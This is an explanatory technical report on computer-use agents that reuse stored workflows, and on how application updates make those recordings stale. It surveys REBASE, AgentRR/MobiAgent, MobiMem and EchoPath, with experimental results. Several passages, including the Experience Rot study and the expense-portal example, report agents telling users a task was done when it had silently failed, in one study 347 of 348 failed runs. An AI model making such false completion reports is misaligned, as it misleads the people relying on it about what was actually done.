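# Stale workflow memories and cached action sequences after application updates

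## What agents store, and how an update makes it wrong

A computer-use agent is a program that operates ordinary software through the screen, with a language model choosing each click and keystroke. People use these agents for chores like booking a meeting or filing an expense report. Because many of these chores recur every week or month, developers let an agent save a procedure that worked and reuse it. The saved procedure, called a stored workflow, can be a list of exact clicks, a program, or written instructions. It describes the application as it was when the procedure was recorded. If the vendor later changes the application, part of the workflow may become stale, meaning that it is no longer correct for the current version, and often no error message appears.

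### The agent loop and the price of repetition

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, developer documentation for its Claude models, describes a task that begins with a plain-language instruction and a set of tools for taking screenshots, clicking and typing. Claude replies with a requested action, such as a left click 512 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 742 from the top. The developer's software performs the action and returns the result, usually with a new screenshot, which Claude uses to choose its next action. This cycle, which Anthropic calls the agent loop, ends when Claude requests no more actions or the loop reaches the developer's limit on the number of rounds.

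*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes the same loop formally. At step i, the model L takes the instruction q, a text memory M and the current observation oᵢ, and produces an action, L(q, M, oᵢ) → aᵢ. The action then changes the state of the environment, T(sᵢ, aᵢ) → sᵢ₊₁. Only M can carry anything over from one task to the next, so if nothing is added to M, the agent has no more to work from on its fiftieth expense report than on its first.

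Nearly all of an agent's running time goes to model calls. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two agents of that year, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 desktop tasks. GTA1 spent about 75 percent of its running time on planning and 23 percent on further model calls that judged the candidate plans. Screenshots and actions together took about 1 percent. An agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which takes a person with basic computer experience under 30 seconds. The average GTA1 task cost $2.43. The models in that study are now old, but agents still follow the same basic loop of taking a screenshot, planning and acting.

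Long tasks also cost more per step, because many agents send the whole history with every request. An agent that keeps all its screenshots sends one at the first step, two at the second and so on, for a total of n(n+1)/2 over n steps, or 210 over 20 steps. Anthropic estimates that each screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units in which providers bill text and images, so the screenshots in a 20-step task use 210,000 to 378,000 tokens. Developers can reduce the cost by dropping old screenshots or caching the repeated part of the request, but the agent still has to wait for the model at each step.

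Office tasks run longer than 20 steps. In the showcase task of *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the XLANG Lab, the agent files an expense claim by reading a guideline, extracting the right amount from messy receipts, comparing e-mail with bank records and filling in an old reimbursement portal. Across the benchmark's 108 tasks, GPT-5.5 and two Claude Opus models cost on average between about $25 and $76 a task in mid-2026, and the best of them completed about a fifth of the tasks. Part of that cost is for judgement, such as deciding which of two conflicting receipts counts, which no recording can replace, and the rest is for working out the route through the portal, which is the same every month.

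A stored workflow keeps that route. Replay runs the stored actions again, while in fresh reasoning the model reads the current screen and decides the next action without a stored workflow. In *PreAct*, Li (2026) measured replays at 8.5 to 13 times the speed of fresh reasoning, with no model call for each step.

### One expense report, stored four ways

Suppose an employee uses an agent to claim a taxi fare every month in a company's web portal. The agent opens Expenses, presses New report, types the amount, chooses Travel, attaches the receipt and presses Submit. It succeeds once, and the developer wants to save the run.

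The simplest record is a list of actions with screen coordinates, such as clicking at (1180, 640) and typing 42.50. This is an action cache, meaning exact actions that software can run again without calling a model. A few lines of code can replay it if the window is the same size as before. The cache stores where the agent clicked but not what was there.

A sturdier action cache names the target, storing a step such as "press the button labelled Submit". It can take the name from the accessibility tree, a structured list of the elements on the screen with their roles and labels, which operating systems and browsers expose and screen readers also use. *REBASE* (Wu, Huang and Zhao, 2026) saves four things about each target: its role, its label, its position and a short code computed from the two elements that enclose it. During replay, an element on the new screen counts as the same target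 if the role and code agree, the position is close and the label has changed by no more than about one character in five. The match can therefore survive a label change from "Receipt" to "Receipts", but not from "Submit" to "Send for approval".

An agent can also store a run as a small program with checks. Li's system turns a successful run into a series of states, each with a test of the screen, and puts the actions between them. In the expense example, one state would require that a field labelled Amount be visible before the program types the amount. The amount is a parameter, so the program also works for next month's fare. Testing the screen before an action is called a check before acting. If the test fails, the agent reasons afresh instead of following the program, a switch known as fallback. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) lets each step hold both code and a written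 procedure, with tests before and after the code, so that one broken step can fall back while the others still run as code.

Finally, the agent can keep written instructions. OpenAI's *Record & Replay* describes a feature of the coding agent Codex that watches a user perform a task on a Mac and drafts a skill from it. A skill is a named, reusable procedure that the agent loads when a task calls for it. It explains when to use the procedure, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to verify the result. OpenAI's first example is filing an expense. For the taxi fare, the skill might read: "Start a new report, enter the amount on the receipt, choose Travel, attach the receipt and submit. Check that the report appears as Submitted." The model still reads every screen and chooses every action, so written instructions help it avoid wrong turns but don't reduce the work of each step.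 OpenAI advises recording only workflows whose steps are stable.

*Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off in how concrete a stored record is. A precise record replays quickly and reliably when little has changed, but even a slight change can make it fail. A general record still works after more changes, but the model must fill in the details, and a weak model may fill them in wrongly.

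### What changes in an update

*App Update Frequency Statistics 2026* (42matters, 2026) reports that developers update 398 of the 1,000 Google Play apps with the most ratings at least weekly, 756 at least monthly and 964 at least yearly. An employee who files once a month through one of these apps would encounter a new release about three times out of four. Many releases don't change the relevant screens, however. For each app in their experiments, Wu and colleagues had to pick the next release that changed the accessibility tree somewhere along a recorded path.

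Apps were already being updated frequently in 2016, when McIlroy, Ali and Hassan studied such apps in the Google Play store. They found that frequent releases go with higher ratings, according to *Role of CI Adoption in Mobile App Success* (2026). An agent's owner has even less control over changes to websites. El Hattami and colleagues point out that a company can often keep a desktop program at a fixed version, and that providers of programming interfaces usually announce breaking changes, whereas a website's layout can change without notice.

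Wu and colleagues sort updates into four types. Relayouts move elements, renames change labels, reflows add or remove steps, and policy updates interrupt the workflow with a new dialog or permission prompt. The table gives a worked example of each type, using a plausible update to the expense portal.

| Update to the portal | Screen coordinates | Named elements | Program with checks | Written instructions |
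|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relayout: Submit moves to the top, and Save draft takes its old place | Replay presses Save draft | Replay finds Submit, unless the record also demands the old position | As for named elements, with fallback if the search fails | Still correct, unless the text gives the button's location |
| Rename: Submit becomes Send for approval | Still correct | Replay finds no Submit and stops | The check fails and fresh reasoning takes over | The model can usually match the new label to the purpose |
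| Reflow: Submit now opens a review page with a second button | Replay ends on the review page with the claim unsent | Same result | Same result, unless a check looks for the confirmation | The model may press the second button, or stop where the text stops |
| Policy update: a dialog asks the employee to confirm the travel rules | The click lands on whatever part of the dialog covers the old point | Replay finds no target, or presses a button behind the dialog to no effect | The check fails if the dialog hides what it looks for | The model must decide alone whether to confirm |

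No form of storage is safest for every update. A record of coordinates still works after the rename, while a record of named elements breaks. Written instructions adapt to the most changes, but they can fail too. *MAGNET* (2026), a memory system for agents on graphical interfaces, starts from the observation that text-only descriptions of workflows are vulnerable when interface elements change their appearance. An instruction to press the paper-plane icon is of little use once designers have replaced the icon with a tick. The travel-rules dialog is a different problem because the demonstration never included a declaration in the employee's name. A model that gets past the dialog may be agreeing to something the employee has not read.

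Real updates often mix the types. Between versions 12.0.0 and 16.0.6 of GitLab, a web application where software teams keep their code, the developers changed the project navigation, the management pages and the steps for altering settings. The move from Magento 1 to Magento 2, two generations of a program for running online shops, reorganised menus, forms and the sequence for saving a product. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) uses both pairs of versions to test whether learned skills survive such changes. It deliberately excludes minor cosmetic changes, so these pairs resemble a major redesign more than an ordinary weekly release.

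### Loud and silent failure

When the portal renames Submit, a replay that searches for the old label finds nothing. The run stops, or the agent reasons through the step again. The failure is easy to detect because the software registers an error. It is also fairly minor, since the claim has not gone out and recovery takes a few model calls or a minute of the employee's time.

The new review page does more damage. Submit still has the same role and label, and the click works. The recording ends there, so the agent reports that it has filed the claim, although the claim is still unsent on a page that did not exist when the agent made the recording. A silent failure is a stale step that still finds something to act on and so raises no error. Wu and colleagues define it as a case where the recorded target still matches an element by role and label, but the action leads to the wrong next screen.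 The agent then carries on until some later element is missing or the task ends. They contrast this with automated software tests, where a script with a broken step stops.

Coordinates are the form most prone to silent failure, because a click at a given point nearly always hits something. Named elements fail with a visible error more often, but they too can fail silently at the review page, where the right button is on the screen. A check made only before the action misses the mistake for the same reason. Catching it requires comparing the screen after the action with the one in the recording. Even a program with many checks can lack one at the end. In Li's example program, which adds a contact to a phone, every state except the last names an element that must be visible. The last has only a marker for the end of the task, and Li relies on a separate trial run, before the program enters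 the store, to show that it works.

A check that runs after an action also comes too late to prevent it. That hardly matters if a stale click saved a draft, but if it sent a payment, the money has already gone when the check finds the error. Some silent failures also leave every screen looking right. Suppose the update changes Amount to mean the fare before tax and adds an optional Tax field beneath it. The replay types the full fare under Amount, each later step finds its target, and the confirmation page appears as recorded. The agent submits a wrong claim even though all its checks passed. Only a test of the result itself, comparing the sum on the submitted report with the sum on the receipt, would find the error.

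Stale recordings can therefore be worse than none. Wu and colleagues tested an agent on new versions of nine Android apps, and its success rate (the share of attempted tasks it completed) was 10.1 percentage points lower with old recordings than without any stored workflow.

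## REBASE: nine Android apps before and after an update

Wu and colleagues ran the experiment behind that figure in September 2026. They took two releases of each of nine Android apps and had an agent work on the newer one. In some runs the agent had recordings from the older release, in others it had recordings from the newer release, and in others it had none. The agent without recordings is called the base agent, and its score shows how well the model does by reading the screen alone.

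Wu and colleagues used Jetson boards, small Nvidia computers for robots and similar devices, to imitate phones with a built-in agent. A phone can run only a small model, so the agent relies on an action cache, with a second copy in the cloud. The model was Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about eight billion parameters. They built the REBASE repair protocol to keep both copies of the cache correct, and tested it on the same nine apps.

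### What the old recordings cost

Wu and colleagues tested 45 combinations of app and task across the nine apps. After the update, the agent attempted each combination five times with each of three random seeds, for a total of 45 × 5 × 3 = 675 runs per condition.

| What the agent carried | Success rate | Successful runs out of 675 |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings from the old release | 37.6% | 254 |
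| Nothing (the base agent) | 47.7% | 322 |
| Recordings from the new release | about 93% | about 630 |

All three conditions ran on the new release, so the differences between them can't come from the new release being harder to use. Recordings from the new release nearly doubled the base agent's success rate. With recordings from the old release, the agent had 68 fewer successes than with no recordings, a drop of about a fifth. The 675 runs all involve the same nine updates, so they aren't independent evidence.

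In 62.2 percent of the executions, a broken step failed silently because it still found an element to act on, and the agent noticed the mismatch only about three steps later. That is a long delay for a phone task. *AndroidWorld* (2024), the standard test for phone agents, has 116 tasks in ordinary Android apps. *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of an agent that runs on the phone itself, reports that these tasks take about thirteen steps on average.

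A small model also has difficulty recovering from an error. *AndroidFlux* (2026), a study of how phone agents recover from mistakes, started Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct from the point of a first error, and the model recovered in at most 33 of 80 cases. A stale recording can cause such an error on a task that the agent might otherwise have finished.

The base agent's 47.7 percent is about what this model usually scores. *AndroidFlux* lists results of 47.6, 48.3 and 54.3 percent for it on the 116 AndroidWorld tasks. Mobile-Agent-v3-7B, a model of similar size built for operating interfaces, reached 67.2 percent. A stronger base agent would have less to gain from a correct recording. It is harder to predict whether it would also lose less from a stale one, because it might recover more often but would also have more successes to lose.

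Two other experiments found the same pattern. El Hattami and colleagues let agents build up memories on GitLab 15 and then gave them 180 tasks on GitLab 18.9. An agent using the written workflows of Agent Workflow Memory completed 88 tasks when it started afresh on the new version and 62 when it used its old memory. ReasoningBank, which stores general lessons from past runs, completed 90 afresh and 70 with its old memory. When starting afresh, every method did better on the newer versions than on GitLab 15, so again the new release itself was not the cause of the drop. El Hattami and colleagues' own system, which tests the page before and after each step, completed 110 tasks afresh and 111 with its old workflows.

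In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested agents that scheduled events, managed tasks and sent mail by calling tools directly, without using screens. The researchers silently changed one detail of the tool between an earlier task and the final one. In one case, a calendar's participant field was renamed from "attendees" to "guests". The agent wrote "attendees" again, the calendar accepted the request but ignored the unknown field, and the agent told the user that the event was scheduled. When the documentation was incomplete, agents succeeded in 63 percent of runs without experience, in every run with valid experience, and in 23 percent with out-of-date experience. When the documentation was complete, agents still reported 347 of 348 failed runs as done.

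Xu and colleagues also looked at why the agents didn't notice. Agents with experience searched the documentation before their first write in at most 6 percent of runs, whether or not the experience was still valid. Telling them about the update barely helped. This is a reason to put the check in ordinary software that runs at every step, as REBASE does, rather than rely on the model to check its own memory.

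### Which changes do the damage

Tool calls show a similar split between loud and silent failure. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, old experience did less harm when the agent could see the change. Agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in 49 percent of runs when the tool's definition listed the new field or value. They succeeded in 15 to 31 percent when a number kept its range but changed its meaning (for example, priority 1 went from highest to lowest) and the documentation didn't explain the meaning.

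Changes in appearance seem to matter much less, at least for stored programs. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) replayed programs without any model calls under nine staged changes to a device. Five changed how the screen looked (larger text, smaller text, a different display density, a French interface and a dark theme). Among programs that had worked before, these changes broke none of those written by two of the three models and 10 percent of those written by the third. The other four changes were interruptions (a notification, a low-battery warning, a permission dialog and a fake update prompt), which broke between 83 and 100 percent of the programs.

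The interruptions resemble the policy updates in Wu and colleagues' classification. Those programs had no model to fall back on, so the figures show how often replay breaks but are weak evidence of how often a complete agent would fail. An agent that can dismiss a notification loses a step or two. A permission dialog is harder to handle, because dismissing it may deny a permission the task needs.

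### The element fingerprint and the two-part check

REBASE compares each recorded step with the live app twice, once before the tap and once after it.

REBASE saves each target's role, label, position and code as a fingerprint. Before tapping, the device looks for the recorded target in the accessibility tree, and the match tolerates a change of about one character in five in the label. If an update changes a button's label from "Add expense" to "New expense", three of the 11 characters differ, or 27 percent, so the match fails even though a user would still recognise the button.

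The fingerprint can therefore raise a false alarm. Developers may wrap the button in an extra container, which changes the code but not the screen, or a designer may move the button to the other side of the page. In both cases the recorded route is still right, and the mistake leads only to an unnecessary repair. Missing a real change is worse. If the update gives the button a new function but keeps its name and place, all four parts of the fingerprint match and the device goes ahead with the recorded route.

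The device therefore also checks after the tap, comparing the screen that appears with the one recorded after that action. If they don't correspond, the replay stops and the device starts a repair. The check before the tap is a lookup in a list that the operating system already maintains, so it needs no model call. Other researchers have worked out when more demanding checks are worth running.

### A step that passes before the tap and fails after it

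For example, an agent might learn to move a task to another day in a to-do app. The recorded steps are to open the task "Call the dentist", tap the date, choose Friday and press a tick labelled "Done" in the top corner. In the old release, "Done" saved the change and returned to the task list. In the new release, the app saves changes automatically, and the same tick marks the task as completed and leaves its page open.

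The first three steps replay correctly. Before the fourth, the device finds a button labeled "Done" in the same corner and the same toolbar. The fingerprint matches, so the device presses the button. In the recording, the list appears after this step, but the screen still shows the page for "Call the dentist", so the second comparison fails and the replay stops. By then the app has wrongly marked the task as done.

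No version of the fingerprint could have prevented this. In the notation of the agent loop, the app turns the screen s and the action a into a new screen T(s, a). The update changed T but not the part of s that the fingerprint covers, so a check that approves the tap on the old release also approves it on the new one. A check of the whole screen might do better if the designers had added a clue elsewhere, such as a line reading "Changes save automatically". Without a clue, the only way to detect the change is to perform the action and look at the result.

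REBASE therefore allows one wrong action at such a step but, unlike plain replay, then stops. The unchecked agent went on for about three more steps. Once the repair exists, later runs on the same release use the corrected step. In the experiment, the full protocol executed 0.1 stale steps per run, compared with 3.7 without the device's checks.

Even one wrong tap is too risky on some buttons, so Ying and colleagues add a safeguard to their own agent. Before the agent taps a control labelled "submit", "pay" or similar, a fast model checks whether the screen shows every value the task requires. On a test phone, this stopped an order for two copies when the user had asked for three. The safeguard would not help in the dentist example, because the date on the screen was correct and only the button's effect had changed.

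### Repair in the cloud

REBASE starts a repair when the app's version number changes or when a recorded step fails on the device. Wu and colleagues call these mechanisms the update clock and the failure clock.

When the version number changes, the cloud replays its own copy of the recordings on the new release. This exposes some broken steps without touching any user's data. Li's PreAct similarly tests a program before storing it. If the cloud had replayed the to-do recording, it would have marked as complete a dentist's appointment that existed only on a test machine, and the phone could have received the corrected path before the user needed it.

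Wu and colleagues separate out as "blind" the version pairs whose changes the cloud's replay could not detect. Because the replay can miss changes, the device checks every recorded step, whatever the cloud has found. When a step fails, the device sends the cloud increasing amounts of evidence until the cloud can work out a repair. It starts with the fingerprint, then sends a diff (a list of changes in the part of the accessibility tree around the target), then a crop of the screen, and finally the full screenshot.

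If an update changes "Save" to "Keep", the diff may be only two lines, one removing the "Save" button and one adding a "Keep" button in the same toolbar. Those lines take up well under a kilobyte and contain everything the cloud needs to correct the step. A diff helps less if the new button is an icon without a label, because it would show only that an unlabeled button has appeared, and the cloud would need a picture.

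The cloud repaired 27.4 percent of failures with the fingerprint alone and 79.1 percent with the diff. Larger kinds of evidence added only about nine points more. Identifying the missing element is seldom enough, because the cloud also needs information about what replaced it. With that information, a picture of the rest of the screen usually adds little.

The cloud returns a patch, a corrected piece of the recording that the device can execute directly, and stores it under the app's version number. Another phone with the same release can fetch the patch without sending its own evidence, while a phone that hasn't updated continues with the original path. Without the version number, a repair for the new release could overwrite a recording that was still correct on the old one.

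Sharing patches reduces the number of repairs because different phones run into the same broken steps. The updates broke 42 steps, and each of three real devices ran into 81.7 percent of them. If 100 phones each requested their own repairs, the cloud would have to work out about 0.817 × 42 × 100 ≈ 3,430. With version numbers, it needs to work out each of the 42 about once, or roughly 82 times fewer. Wu and colleagues simulated a fleet of 100 devices from recorded runs and found a similar reduction, with 80 times fewer repairs when the version number was used.

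Within one run after the update, the agent succeeded as often with repaired recordings as with fresh ones. REBASE used 708 times fewer bytes and 47.3 times fewer cloud calls than a method that sends screenshots to the cloud. When the connection speed dropped from 50 to 2 megabits per second, REBASE's runs still took about 33 seconds, while runs that sent screenshots slowed from 48 to 61 seconds. These timings cover three of the version pairs.

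The device also used less energy with recordings, about 702 joules per run compared with 1,730 without them, because replay avoids most of the model calls. A typical repair used 17 joules, far less than the next run saves.

### What each part contributes

Wu and colleagues then removed or altered one part of the protocol at a time.

| Change to the protocol | Result |
|---|---|
| The cloud does not replay its recordings after an update | Success falls by 3.3 points, failures reported by devices rise from 74 to 135, and stale steps rise from 0.1 to 2.4 per run |
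| The device does not start a repair when a step fails | Success falls from 88.0% to 56.4% on blind pairs and from 96.7% to 92.7% on the others |
| The cloud cannot obtain the new release | Success stays within 3.3 points, but recovery within one run falls from 83.7% to 76.3% |
| The device does not check recorded steps | Stale steps rise from 0.1 to 3.7 per run, and the device sends 3.2 times as much data |
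| The device always sends a screenshot | Success is unchanged, with 14.4 times as much data |
| The device never sends more than a diff | Success falls by 9.8 points |
| The cloud sends written advice instead of a patch | Success falls by 13.3 points |

Repair after a failed step matters most on the pairs whose changes the cloud can't see. Without it, the agent's success rate falls by 31.6 points on those pairs, compared with 4 points on the others. When the cloud can't examine an app properly, success depends almost entirely on what the device detects. The cloud's advance replay adds only 3.3 points to the success rate, but it moves most of the wrong actions off the user's phone. That benefit would matter more than the added points wherever an action has consequences outside the app.

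The last row is relevant to how agents should store workflows in general. The written advice contained the cloud's findings, but the device's model had to interpret it. Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to the model's size, saying that an eight-billion-parameter model replays a recorded action more reliably than it follows repair advice.

A larger model may well use written guidance better. Ying and colleagues gave their agent, which runs on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a manual the agent had written about a test app. They then replaced two of the app's tabs with a single hub page. With the old manual, the agent reached its destination in 6 steps, compared with 13 to 15 without memory. This was one route in an app built for the test, so it shows only that written guidance can still help after a layout change.

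### How ordinary updates compare

Wu and colleagues picked only releases that had changed a recorded path, so the experiment is a good measure of the loss a stale recording causes once an update has affected it. It does not estimate how often updates do that, so the 10.1-point loss is not what to expect from any given release.

Software testing gives a rough idea of how often updates break recorded paths, since automated tests of an app's screens also name a target and act on it. *Fragility of Layout-Based and Visual GUI Test Scripts* (Coppola, Ardito and Torchiano, 2019) followed a small set of such tests through successive releases of one mobile app and found that each release broke 3 to 4 percent of them. Over the whole period, 20 percent of the tests that found elements by their properties needed at least one change, as did 30 percent of the tests that found them by their image.

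Combining the two studies gives a crude forecast. If a share b of an agent's recordings is as unreliable as the old ones in the REBASE experiment and the rest are as good as fresh ones, its average success rate is 93(1 − b) + 37.6b percent. With b at 3.5 percent, the result is about 91 percent. The average falls to the base agent's 47.7 percent only when b reaches about 82 percent. By this estimate, an agent that never checked its recordings would still do much better with them than without them for many releases.

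The forecast treats all failures as equal, though, which favours the careless agent. A base agent that gets stuck may leave the work undone, while a replay that silently goes wrong may do the wrong work. The count of test failures also comes from a small test suite for a single app. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* faced the same gap in the evidence, and its cost calculations assume how often disruptive changes occur.

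### Open-source apps, and apps that need an account

The nine apps are open-source, as are the ones in AndroidWorld. *AndroidWorld* took its apps from F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android software, so that researchers could keep the exact version fixed. It also required apps to work without a login and keep their data on the device. These choices make an experiment repeatable. They particularly suit REBASE because the cloud can install any release and replay a recording without a user account.

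Commercial apps are harder to test. For example, the cloud can't replay a transfer in a banking app to check the result. The ablation in which the cloud couldn't obtain the new release covers part of this problem, and the agent performed fairly well there. It does not cover apps that look different to different users of the same release. Companies often show a new layout to only some customers, or switch it on from their servers without issuing a new version. The version number then no longer identifies the interface, so a patch that is correct on one phone could be wrong on another, and the device's own checks would have to catch the mistake.

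Orsini, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Graphs Are Maps*, name such varying layouts as a known cause of failure for their own navigation memory. They also tested old memories on updated versions of Instagram, about five months newer, and eBay, about ten weeks newer. The memory described in words each destination and the pages leading to it. In 27 tasks that only required reaching the right page, the agent succeeded in 11 with the old records and in 11 without any. With short hints about individual transitions, it succeeded in 15.

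These results look milder than Wu and colleagues', but the probe is too small to contradict them. A loss of 10.1 points on 27 tasks would be fewer than three tasks. The memories also differ, because a description such as "Settings, then Privacy" leaves the agent to find the button itself. The agent without memory also fell from 14 successes to 11 after the updates, so part of the difficulty came from the new versions themselves.

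Results from familiar open-source apps may also overstate how well the model would do on other apps. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) tested 11 agents on the same kinds of task in the original AndroidWorld apps and in other apps for the same purpose. They succeeded in 38.7 percent of tasks in the originals and 27.3 percent in the others. The agents had no recordings, so stale ones did not cause the drop. On less familiar apps the base agent would probably score lower than 47.7 percent, and a correct recording would help it more. It might also be slower to notice that a recording had gone stale, since it would know less about what the screen should look like.

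The results also depend on the accessibility tree, which was available for every failure that Wu and colleagues measured. On a screen without a usable tree, REBASE lacks the two kinds of evidence that take the least computation and has to begin with a crop. Games, custom drawing areas and some web pages inside apps often expose little or nothing in the tree. In a test by Ying and colleagues, a model found 51.7 percent of the elements on 14 phone screens from the picture alone, and 63.7 percent with text recognition added. A fingerprint built from such a reading would miss many of its targets even if the app never changed.

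### The strong model that needs no recording

Wu and colleagues also ran a strong cloud model on the same tasks without stored paths. It reached 97.5 percent, higher than the small model with fresh recordings. It also used the least energy on the device, 152 joules per run, because the model ran in the cloud.

That result shows this set of tasks can be done without recordings. The recordings let a small model on the device approach the performance of a large one in the cloud, which is useful when cloud calls are expensive, connections are slow or users want to keep the contents of the screen on the phone. A user with a fast connection and no objection to sending screenshots could avoid stale recordings by using the large model without any.

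Other evidence suggests that the 97.5 percent result is not specific to these apps. Ying and colleagues' agent completed 86.5 percent of all 116 AndroidWorld tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, under the benchmark's strict limit on steps, and the public leaderboard includes nearly perfect scores. As such models become cheaper, speed and privacy will be stronger reasons to use recordings on phones than success rates.

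The comparison leaves out a setup that many businesses use, a strong model with a store of past workflows. The cloud model had no old recordings to follow, so its score doesn't show whether it would have noticed outdated ones. Xu and colleagues found that all six of their models repeated outdated tool calls, although the same models nearly always succeeded when they had complete documentation and no earlier experience to copy.

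## MobiAgent and EchoPath: checking or finding the target again before a replayed click

REBASE depends on the accessibility tree, but MobiAgent and EchoPath work from screenshots. MobiAgent, a phone agent from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reads the spot it is about to tap and drops the recorded tap if the content there has changed. EchoPath, a desktop system from Johns Hopkins University and Amazon, searches the screen for the recorded target and moves the click to the target's current location.

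### AgentRR: one task at two levels of detail

MobiAgent grew out of AgentRR (Agent Record & Replay), which Feng and colleagues proposed at the same university in May 2025. AgentRR works in three phases. In the record phase, it stores every screen and action, with full detail about the element the user touched and only a simplified layout of the rest of the page.

In the summary phase, a language model or a conversion script turns the recordings into what Feng and colleagues call experiences, at two or more levels. A low-level experience is a script of exact operations, with variables for the values that change from task to task. It works only while the application's layout stays the same. A high-level experience is a written plan that doesn't depend on a particular device or layout.

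During replay, AgentRR prefers the low-level script if the device and application are the same as during recording. The script runs quickly and needs little or no help from a model. If the device or application has changed, AgentRR prefers the high-level plan, and a local model works out the clicks. It also switches to the plan if the script fails.

The rule only works if the agent can tell that the application has changed in a way that matters. An agent that discarded its scripts at every release would lose most of the speed it had gained from them.

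AgentRR also attaches check functions to each experience. A check function can be a few lines of code, or a description in words that a small model applies, and the user can inspect it before trusting it. Feng and colleagues list four things to verify:

- The steps follow a permitted order, so that, for example, no payment goes out before the user confirms it.
- The conditions for a step hold, such as earlier form fields being complete.
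- The values match the user's request.
- Safety rules hold throughout, including the right number of repetitions in a loop.

AgentRR was tested on a web form, with two runs recorded by the user, one filling in the fields in order and one out of order. It later would not fill in the date after the gate field, because neither recording had done so, although the form would have allowed it. This protects the user from a model that departs from the recordings, but the check function can go stale. If a redesign unlocked the date only after the user had chosen a gate, the check would reject the only order that worked, though the failure would at least be easy to notice.

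### MobiAgent's action tree

*MobiAgent* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2025) builds AgentRR into a phone agent with three models. A planner writes the task plan, a decider names the next action in words, such as "click search button", and a grounder turns those words into a box on the screen. The system stores the output of all three. The boxes are the fastest to replay but also the quickest to go out of date.

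MobiAgent arranges stored actions as a tree. Each node is a screen, and each branch is an action together with the tasks that have used it. Ordering milk and ordering bread from the same grocery app share the branches for opening the app and tapping the search bar, then split where the search word is typed. A new task starts at the root, and at every node the software decides whether a stored action fits.

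Two small models make that decision from the wording of the tasks. One turns a task description and a depth l in the tree into a list of numbers, v⁽ˡ⁾. A past task j becomes a candidate for the current task i if the cosine similarity of their lists reaches a threshold:

S(vᵢ⁽ˡ⁾, vⱼ⁽ˡ⁾) ≥ τ₁

The other model then scores each candidate against the current task, and the action counts as reusable if any score reaches a second threshold, τ₂. Zhang and colleagues trained both models on real runs, treating two tasks as a match at depth l if their first l actions were the same.

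Neither model takes the screen as input. After an update, "order milk" is as similar to "order bread" as before, so both models still allow the old action. MobiAgent therefore needs a separate check that the button is still there.

### Reading the box again

When MobiAgent first taps a target, it runs OmniParser, a screen-reading tool made of small vision models, and stores the target's box and its content. Before replaying the tap in another task, it runs OmniParser again and checks whether the content of that box has changed. If it has, MobiAgent discards the stored action and calls the decider.

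Suppose an update adds a promotional bar to a shopping app and pushes the "Checkout" button 80 pixels up the screen. The button's old box now contains part of the bar, so the check fails even though the button is still visible. The agent then works out that step again, which takes a few extra seconds.

Pages with repeated controls are riskier. If an update adds a row to a product list, the box that held the "Add" button for milk may now hold the "Add" button for cream. The content of the box is the same, so the check passes and the replayed click adds the wrong product to the basket.

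The box check also helps when the two small models approve the wrong action. The next screen then looks different from the recording, so the next check fails and the decider usually goes back a page. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such mistakes don't cause errors in the final result. That is reasonable for navigation mistakes, but not when the wrong action sends a message or is the final step.

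Zhang and colleagues measured how often the agent could replay under two patterns of use:

- With requests spread evenly over the apps' functions, replay supplied 30 to 60 percent of the actions.
- With 80 percent of requests concentrated on 20 percent of the tasks, replay supplied 60 to 85 percent.

More than 99 percent of the replayed actions were correct, and complex tasks such as food delivery and shopping ran two to three times as fast. But if each action had a 99 percent chance of being correct and errors were independent, ten replayed actions would all be correct only about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). The experiment didn't include an application update. An update would affect the box check more than the choice of task.

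### From the box to the element

Later in 2025 the same laboratory replaced the box check. *Beyond Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes MobiMem, which searches the app's interface structure for the recorded element. It compares the element's resource ID (the internal name the developer gave it), class (such as button or text field) and text, allowing small differences, so a button that has moved still matches. If nothing matches, MobiMem discards the action, lets the model take over, and stores the new run for next time.

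MobiMem can also resume replay after a step that needs a new value. For tasks of the same kind, it separates the fixed steps from the variable ones. When a user books a train to a different city, it can reuse the recorded steps before and after the one that enters the city's name.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 454 tasks in eight categories, including email, hotel booking and food delivery. Replay supplied 37.5 percent of the actions when MobiMem reused only the shared beginnings of tasks, 59.7 percent with templates written by a model, and 77.3 percent with templates written by people. With the human templates, average task time on a server fell from 14.1 to 8.6 seconds for a four-billion-parameter model and from 38.0 to 16.2 seconds for GUI-Owl-7B. On a phone's own processor, the smaller model took 153.2 seconds per task without stored actions, and most tasks took between 10 and 50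 seconds with them. A flagship smartphone already includes the replay feature.

The new check needs the interface structure that OmniParser could do without, so it brings back the weakness on screens without a usable tree.

### EchoPath: a stored procedure with declared inputs

*EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) works only from the image of the screen. It is meant for office work in which an agent repeatedly updates records, fills in forms and exports reports.

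An agent first performs the task from scratch, using a median of about 572,000 tokens and 4.5 minutes. A separate evaluator then checks the result, such as the finished file. If it is correct, a model removes the unnecessary steps, about 30 percent of the total, and EchoPath stores the rest.

Each stored procedure lists the inputs that may change. For example, a procedure that updates a client record might allow changes to the client's name and new address, but not to the clicks or the save command. Before a replay, a model compares the new task with the stored one and can run the procedure as it is, replace the listed inputs, or reject the procedure. In a test, the software applied all 50 permitted replacements and blocked all 50 attempts to change a fixed action.

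EchoPath chooses a procedure by a score between 0 and 1. Six yes-or-no tests contribute up to 0.60, and the similarity s between the wording of the new task and the old one contributes up to 0.40. The six tests cover matters such as whether the application's name matches and whether the original result was correct. All of them must pass, and the total must reach 0.75:

0.60 + 0.40s ≥ 0.75, so s ≥ 0.375

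The score does not include the application's version, so a procedure recorded on last year's release scores as well as one recorded yesterday. EchoPath has to detect the difference on the screen.

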